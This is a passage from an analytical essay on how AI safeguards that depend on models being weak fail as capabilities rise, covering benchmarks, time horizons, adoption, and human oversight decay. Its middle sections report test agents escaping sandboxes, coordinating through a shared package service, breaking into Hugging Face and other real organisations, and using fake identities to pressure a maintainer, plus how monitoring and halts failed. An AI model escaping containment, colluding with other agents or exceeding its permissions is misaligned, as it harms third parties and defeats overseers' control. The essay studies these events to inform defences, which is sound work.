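| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
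| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The scoring makes the rise look steeper than it was. A model that finished only the first level of a five-level game, using three times as many moves as a human, would score about 0.7%, so Claude Opus 4.6 could have made some progress on the easy levels. But it was far from finishing the games, and in the spring the foundation still thought that even the latest reasoning models "show limited ability to cover novel domains". Five months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

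The two columns of scores differ because of the harness, or scaffolding, around the model. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points higher and cost less to run. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

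That headline goes too far, because GPT-6 Astra also scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the standard setup. But the gap between setups shows how much elicitation matters. An evaluator who had only the standard setup would have followed the rules and still badly underestimated the model. GPT-6.2 Astra shows the same pattern. It scored 100% with the adapter, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), but 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

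Scores rose almost as quickly on an earlier test in the series. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on its static puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) cautioned that scores below 5% were probably noise. In December 2026, the winning team in the foundation's competition on those puzzles scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

The foundation suspects that developers had trained models on large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' usual colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A weakness at novel tasks can therefore disappear because the tasks stop being novel. Such training would not make a model good at everything unfamiliar, but a company whose work resembles that of thousands of others should expect developers to train on similar work.

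### How small gains transform long tasks

Suppose a task takes *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, any mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent. The chance of finishing is then *p*ⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success over 50 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 78% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 95% |

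Someone who watches the model one step at a time would hardly notice its success rate per step rising from 99% to 99.9%, because it nearly always gets the step right either way. But on 500-step jobs, the model would go from almost never finishing to finishing more often than not. Under these assumptions, cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies the length of task the model can complete half the time by ten, from about 69 steps to about 693.

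Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 was too clumsy for complicated sabotage depended on errors accumulating in this way. This kind of protection can seem reliable until shortly before it fails.

In practice, a model's mistakes cluster on certain tasks rather than occurring independently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to the limit of its ability, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A plausible reason is that some tasks contain a step the model cannot do at all. Greater reliability elsewhere would not help with those tasks, but if the model learned the missing step, it could start succeeding on all of them at once.

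An agent can also notice and repair its mistakes. If it repairs nine out of ten, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step performs like one that is 99.9% reliable, so better self-checking can lengthen the tasks it can complete as much as better work does. Early mistakes can shorten them by misleading the agent in every later step. The formula therefore predicts a particular agent's performance poorly, but it explains why agents can go from almost always failing long tasks to routinely completing them when their reliability at each step improves only slightly.

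### New tools and new generations

Better scaffolding can greatly improve an unchanged model's performance on one task and have no effect on another. On a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a handcrafted harness. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

The foundation takes this as evidence that handcrafted harnesses don't measure general intelligence, since their benefits don't carry over to new games. That is reasonable for a test of general intelligence. But a company that relies on an agent's weakness is usually concerned with one particular task, and somebody may already have written a harness that lets the agent do it.

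Developers also tend to build good harness ideas into the models themselves. The foundation's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. It began as an outside technique applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built a version of it into o1. An ability that first required specialist software can become standard a year or two later.

Capabilities can change much more at once with a new generation of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes "a striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many tests. The new model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

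Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on February 24, 2026, in the same month as its risk report on Opus 4.6. Staff were soon working with a model for which that report's claims about inability were out of date. Anthropic had seen signs during training that the model would be very capable, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use. The review was a sensible precaution, but 24 hours is very little time to find out which existing arrangements depend on a model being weak.

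Anthropic said the model's gains were above the earlier trend and attributed them to factors other than AI speeding up its research. Later releases also made large gains. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

### What METR's time horizons show

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR gives the model many tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve relating its success to how long each task takes a person, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI system can be left to run.

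Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. At that doubling rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so an organisation that reviewed its agents annually would find that they could handle tasks about ten times as long as at the previous review.

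The exact length of the time horizon is much less certain than the trend. Faisal (2026) pointed out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that people's times on the new tasks are mostly estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

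At the current rate, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress, so anyone planning safeguards around the trend would have the date slightly wrong. The trend itself could be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would be too short compared with the times for easier tasks. The analyst did not have the data to test for this.

The measure has also lagged behind the models. In March, METR (2026) warned that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as its tasks saturated, and that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. In May, it added Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Harder tasks arrived in November, so for about six months the best-known public measure gave little information about the strongest models.

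A 50% success rate is also the wrong standard for harms that must never happen, because a model can become capable of causing them well before it can do so reliably. If failures occurred at a constant rate throughout a task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete tasks of about 180 hours one time in a hundred. METR's results for GPT-5 show that failures are less random than this, so the real figure could be very different.

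The trend may not hold steady either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarised METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

### Are sudden abilities real?

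*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) listed abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in response that many of the apparent leaps in ability came from the choice of metric.

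The way a test is scored can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has five digits and the test gives credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3%, and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores about 59%. As the model steadily improves, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A test that gave credit for each digit would show a smooth rise.

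Newer measures may also make AI progress look faster than it is. ARC-AGI-3 squares its scores, which exaggerates improvement near the top. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have required only modest gains in ability.

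Schaeffer and colleagues make a good case that many abilities that seem to appear suddenly develop gradually. This should make them easier to predict, provided someone measures partial success. But their effects can still be sudden, because people often need the whole answer to be right. For example, a bank transfer with four of five digits correct still goes to the wrong account.

Decisions about whether to use a model have thresholds too. Suppose a job takes an employee eight hours. Checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and if the attempt is bad, the employee still has to do the whole job. Giving the job to the agent first saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than one time in eight, or 12.5%.

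Now suppose the job has 500 independent steps. At 99.5% reliability per step, the agent succeeds 8% of the time, so it is quicker for the employee to do the work. At 99.6%, the agent succeeds 13% of the time, so it is quicker to try the agent first. An improvement of a tenth of a percentage point reverses the decision for every job of this kind, in every company with similar costs. The agent's reliability improved smoothly, but the amount of work that people hand over could change within weeks.

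### The case for slow change

Models remain much weaker at some kinds of work than others. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*).

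Training probably explains why some AI weaknesses disappear faster than others. Developers can easily reward a model for code that runs or a proof that passes verification, but not for choosing a good research question. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that the acceleration might not extend to other areas.

This unevenness is less comforting for safety than for employment. Breaking into a computer system has a checkable result, since the attacker either gets in or does not, so some of the most dangerous abilities are among the easiest for developers to train. Persuading colleagues to accept a bad plan over several months takes more judgment, and models may stay bad at it for longer. But models are improving at tasks that require judgment too. On METR's evaluation-design task, every model was "clearly below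 the bar" a year earlier, and by November Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar".

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) made a stronger case for slow change using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He compared the companies' results on their own employees' tasks with extrapolations from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the real horizons were around 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long.

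Gaps this large suggest that METR's tasks are far tidier than ordinary work, and METR agrees. But if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a gap of 33 to 41 times would close in about a year and a half. Naam argues that horizons on real work are growing more slowly and that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. His comparison depends on converting one set of benchmark scores into another, and some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible for anyone, so the exact ratios are less certain than the direction.

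Unreliability also makes a weakness last longer. An agent that gets a routine task right 97% of the time has about a 46% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 tasks, if its mistakes are independent.

A company would be right not to give important work to an agent that fails unpredictably on routine tasks. But this inconsistency protects poorly against harm, because a model that is right 97% of the time is capable of the task and can do damage whenever it succeeds.

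### When only the model changes

The best-known argument for gradual change is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. They accept that methods could improve suddenly, so their argument doesn't depend on models staying weak. But they expect the economic effects to take decades, because companies have to build applications, reorganise work and learn what can go wrong.

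Electricity is a precedent for slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, its benefits barely showed up in productivity figures. Replacing a factory's power source did little by itself, and large gains came only once owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Caution slows adoption further in high-stakes work, where many organisations still make predictions about people with simple statistical methods that are decades old. Even when many people adopt a product, they can use it very little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

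This evidence is persuasive about new installations but much weaker for a company that already uses an AI agent. Suppose a company has connected an invoice-reconciling agent to its accounts, given it passwords and taught staff how to use it. When the supplier releases a better model, the company may change one line in a settings file, or the supplier may make the switch itself. The new model has the old model's access from that day.

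Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are already over at this point. A regulator may still have to approve the change, as with certain medical devices, or the company may test the new model before using it. Testing is not a dependable barrier, though. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Microsoft released its early Bing chatbot without anticipating that conversations might last more than a few turns.

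Habits would also limit how much the company gains. If staff keep giving the agent ten-minute jobs, its ability to do a week's work brings little benefit until someone reorganises the department. Similarly, old factories gained little from electric motors until they were reorganised to use them.

The risk can arise before that reorganisation. The agent may always have had access to a folder containing an administrator's password, and nobody worried because the old model lost track of what it was doing after twenty steps. A better model could find the password and use it while working on an ordinary invoice, even if nobody had given it a new job or permission.

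Slow adoption protects a company mainly from harms that require people to give an agent more work or more access. It offers little protection when an agent already has enough access to cause harm and has lacked only the skill. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come mainly from deployment, since the agent is already deployed. There is little direct evidence on how often replacing a model exposes this risk, and a company that never recorded its reliance on the old model's weakness would have no particular reason to check.

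## What happened when models outgrew the limits that contained them?

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that models they were testing for dangerous abilities had attacked real computer systems. All three had deliberately switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do, which is safe only if the models stay inside the test environment.

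### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. When researchers published the test in May, the two best models solved 157 and 120 of the tasks and most others solved fewer than 15, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

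The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and were not supposed to have internet access. They sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service that was connected to the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said these controls balanced security and usefulness based on its "understanding of the threat at the time". The arrangement was safe only if no agent could use the package service for other purposes, and it was much safer if agents in separate tests could not work together.

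In May, agents stuck on impossible training tasks began leaving notes for each other in the package service, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. A month later, agents gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed testing on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again by a different route. They looked for ExploitGym solutions, reasoned that the AI platform Hugging Face might host some, and broke into it between July 11 and 13. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

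The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the correct answer. Many kept going because they had read online that the test also checked how a model found the answer, though OpenAI's version had no such check.

Staff saw signs of this activity weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. In late May, one internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advised that the run could continue.

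OpenAI did not stop the tests until an alert on July 19, eight days after the break-in began. The alert came only because the agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face had announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on July 17 to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

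The agents had not hidden what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which models used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI concluded that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that an attacker can attend to only as much as one person could. Many organisations relied on those assumptions, though few would have listed them among their safeguards.

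### Open connections at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The break-ins occurred in six runs, four of them against the same organisation.

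In August, Anthropic found transcripts that its search had missed, including a fourth incident from January, which raised the count to seven runs. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

An outside partner had built the tests, and the test machines had an open internet connection. Nobody had checked, and both companies believed the machines were offline. Claude was told the same. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, so Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

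The January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other three for about three. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything either.

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent created fake identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

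These actions took place between July 25 and 28, just after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's general security monitoring then flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test. It said it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

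AISI was relying on the models' weakness. It made a reasonable decision about one generation of models, then kept applying it to the next. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

### Were these ordinary configuration errors?

A sceptic could say that these incidents happened because people left systems unsecured, and had little to do with how capable the models were. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein made the narrower point that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Disclosures from AISI and Meta have since made a pattern more likely, but it could still be one of careless testing.

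Anthropic's incidents fit this reading best. The models broke into their targets with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and did not have to escape from anything. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if its partner's test environments had been properly isolated.

In July, Anthropic also said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. It later withdrew much of this. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

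Greater capability does not always make this behaviour worse. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Better training probably explains some of the difference, although Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

But capability mattered even where the techniques were simple. Each of Anthropic's runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. A model that lost track of its task after half an hour might not have used the same open connection, and then nobody would have learned it was there.

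AISI's case partly supports the sceptic, because some of its prompts contained a mistake that made the task look impossible without going outside the test. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the correct instructions, and AISI had allowed internet access deliberately.

The OpenAI incident is the hardest to explain as a configuration error. OpenAI made ordinary mistakes, such as giving many agents the same password and letting a run continue after an alert. But the agents also found flaws in the package service that its developer did not know about. Checking the settings would not have revealed those flaws, and when OpenAI fixed one set of flaws, the agents found another way out within a day or so.

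I think most of these models got their opportunities through configuration errors and were capable enough to turn them into break-ins. Organisations probably make such errors about as often with a strong model as with a weak one. With a weak model, most of the errors do no harm, so nobody finds them. A long record without incidents may therefore mean only that the models could not yet exploit the errors.

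### Barriers that are laborious and barriers that are impossible to pass

Many barriers work by making something laborious. Suppose breaking into a small company's database would take an expert 80 hours at $100 an hour, and the data is worth $500. Nobody would spend $8,000 to steal it. If an AI agent can do the same work for $40, the theft becomes profitable even though the company's security hasn't changed.

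Some barriers make a task laborious, while others make it impossible. An administrator's password somewhere in a folder of 10,000 files is protected by the work of searching for it, and that protection weakens as models become more capable. Keeping the password off the machine prevents a model from finding it there, however capable the model is.

Barriers that work by being laborious to get past are especially weak against agents that share what they learn. If a thousand agents each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way through, there is about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If they share a message board, one success is enough for all of them. The difficulty of the tasks also kept OpenAI's agents searching. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved any of a group of 198 ExploitGym tasks, and that group accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed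 on the message board.

OpenAI's first response mostly made escape take more work. In August, it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, strengthened its sandboxes and added network controls. It also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Staff now have to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, the default was to let the run continue.

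On September 20, another research model escaped containment through a gap it found in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. This time the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

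OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Later changes went further. Frontier training used to rely on a filter that a model might get past, and now it is supposed to have no live internet connection at all. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these tests found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Even a company trying to make escape impossible can leave routes that a model could use with enough work, and it may need a very capable model to find them.

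OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also reports that a central system can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, a large improvement on two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system gives the order. In September, a person acknowledged the alert 18 minutes after the suspicious activity, so a working halt at that point would have ended the run after about 19 minutes. A halt limits how long a model can act, so it still relies on the model being unable to do serious harm in that time, and OpenAI will have to keep checking whether this remains true as models get faster.

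### Software that few people could break

Much of the world's software has relied on attacks being laborious. Finding a security flaw and turning it into an attack took rare skill, and the people who had that skill focused on valuable targets. A company with weak passwords could go years without being attacked because nobody capable had a reason to look at it. Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with a fictional target, and the research model that scanned 9,000 addresses had even less reason to choose the one it broke into.

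The skill of finding and exploiting unknown flaws is becoming less scarce. OpenAI's agents did this in both the package service and Hugging Face's systems, and no person directed them to. In August, OpenAI expected many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to be similarly capable soon. In its technical report, it advised organisations in every industry to plan for attackers who find flaws faster and try several routes at once.

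If AI greatly increases the number of known flaws, attacks could rise even if attackers ignore nearly all of them. Suppose people record 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploit 1% in both years. The number of exploited flaws doubles from 500 to 1,000. The percentage could fall while attacks increased if defenders used AI to find many minor flaws that no attacker would use.

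Finding an existing flaw before attackers do gives defenders a chance to repair it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI has a financial interest in this view because it sells security tools to defenders, but the argument is sound if defenders can fix flaws before attackers get models equally good at finding them.

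Fixing flaws may be harder than finding them. OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance among the cybersecurity problems that have persisted for decades. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it. AI can help with much of this work, but a maintainer who goes from two reports a month to fifty still has the same number of hours to decide which repairs to trust. Until users install the repair, the software's safety depends mainly on nobody else having used a similar model to find the flaw.

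## Do people keep checking as AI makes fewer mistakes?

People who check an AI system's work usually find mistakes, which helps keep them checking. Finding mistakes gives reviewers practice at recognising bad answers, a reason to read the next answer carefully, and something to show the employer who pays for the review. As the system improves, reviewers get less of each, even if nobody decides that review matters less.

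Suppose a reviewer checks 20 items a day, 250 days a year, at a cost of $20 an item.

| AI error rate | Errors the reviewer could find | Cost of review per error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Two a day | $200 |
| 1% | One a week | $2,000 |
| 0.1% | One every 50 working days | $20,000 |
| 0.01% | One every two years | $200,000 |

If a typical error costs $1,000 to fix later, review can pay for itself at a 10% error rate but lose money at 1%. Ending review at that point is sensible if only ordinary errors matter. But the reviewer may also have been the only person who could notice much rarer and worse problems, such as a payment to a fraudster or a planted security hole. The employer loses that protection too, because nobody budgeted for it.

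Rare errors also make it hard to tell how well a reviewer catches them. At a 10% error rate, a manager can see how the reviewer handles 40 errors within a month. At 0.1%, this takes eight years unless the manager plants some errors.

These figures apply only if the workload stays the same. If the AI makes a tenth as many mistakes per item but produces ten times as many items, the company has as many errors to find as before, and a reviewer who looks at everything has a tenth of the time for each item.

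### The irony of automation

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Because operators no longer run the plant by hand, they gradually lose the skill and the sense of its current state that they need to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

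Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents. They distinguish several problems that are easily confused. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Approval fatigue sets in when people get so many permission requests that they stop reading them. Skill loss happens more slowly and can leave even an alert reviewer unable to recognise a mistake.

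Automation bias affects professionals too. *The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion piece from the World Economic Forum, cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots missed problems or followed faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% even when pilots had access to the information they needed to catch the mistake.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the best-known experiment on whether better AI makes people try less hard. It starts from a simple model in which checking takes effort, so people check only when the AI's answer looks doubtful enough.

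As a simplified example, suppose checking always reveals the right answer, and a reviewer checks only if the chance of an error is above 5%. If the AI is wrong 6% of the time, the reviewer checks everything and no errors get through. If the AI is wrong 4% of the time, the reviewer checks nothing and every error gets through. More errors therefore get through with the more accurate AI, and this remains true until its error rate approaches zero.

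To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to judge 44 job applications on the candidate's mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured the candidates' real scores. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was and practised with feedback before judging the 32 applications that counted.

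These approximate results come from adding the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| AI accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent much longer on each application than those with the 85%-accurate AI, a statistically significant difference. The one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The group with the worse AI did better on a score that also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, but that difference was only borderline significant.

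The timings also don't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so there is little sign that good AI made them lazier than usual. Recruiters with poor AI took longer, presumably because they expected mistakes. This still supports the idea that AI errors keep people attentive, and that people become somewhat less attentive when the errors stop.

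Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. He also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that the recruitment firm was "very pleased" with the candidates the AI had selected, and the other read that the firm was "pleased", so the wording could have produced some of the effect.

### Does the skill go too?

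The main direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI software can highlight possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, when working without the software. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

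A before-and-after comparison like this cannot rule out other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier.

A newer trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the rates before and after AI use were almost the same. The experienced doctors' rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% to 27.2%,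 and neither change was significant.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unaided performance fell, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the software is removed. That would be encouraging for retraining, but would be little help to someone who has to take over from an AI system partway through a normal working day.

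The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

Colonoscopy is a mild test of skill loss, because the doctor still performs the whole examination and so keeps practicing. A lawyer who stops drafting contracts and only reviews an AI's drafts loses much more practice, and new lawyers might never learn to draft. Mitchell and colleagues worry most about people who are still learning, since they may never acquire the expertise that oversight depends on. Their position paper draws on self-reports and studies of quite different tasks, so it makes skill loss among people who supervise agents plausible but doesn't measure how fast it happens.

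They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task of judging those actions.

### What people do when an agent asks permission

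Coding agents provide unusually good data on approvals because the software records every one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic acknowledges in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that this leads to approval fatigue.

Many users turn off an AI agent's approval requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

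Anthropic described this as growing trust, but there are other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent to begin with. A repost of the study, The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), includes Anthropic's caveat that some users may just be changing the default to suit themselves. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Some had apparently stopped approving each step and instead watched for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention as long as they really are watching.

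Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. The approval rate alone is weak evidence that users weren't checking, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

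The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The agent had not become more reliable in the meantime. The testers had seen a long run of harmless requests, as reviewers of a very reliable system would.

People protecting their own files might have checked more carefully than testers with nothing at stake, but they would have to be much more careful for their checks to be a dependable safeguard.

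An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. In August, Anthropic replaced user approval with auto mode as the default for individual and team plans. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for the change, since it benefits when its agents run longer without interruption. But given these figures, it would have been hard to defend keeping the old default on safety grounds.

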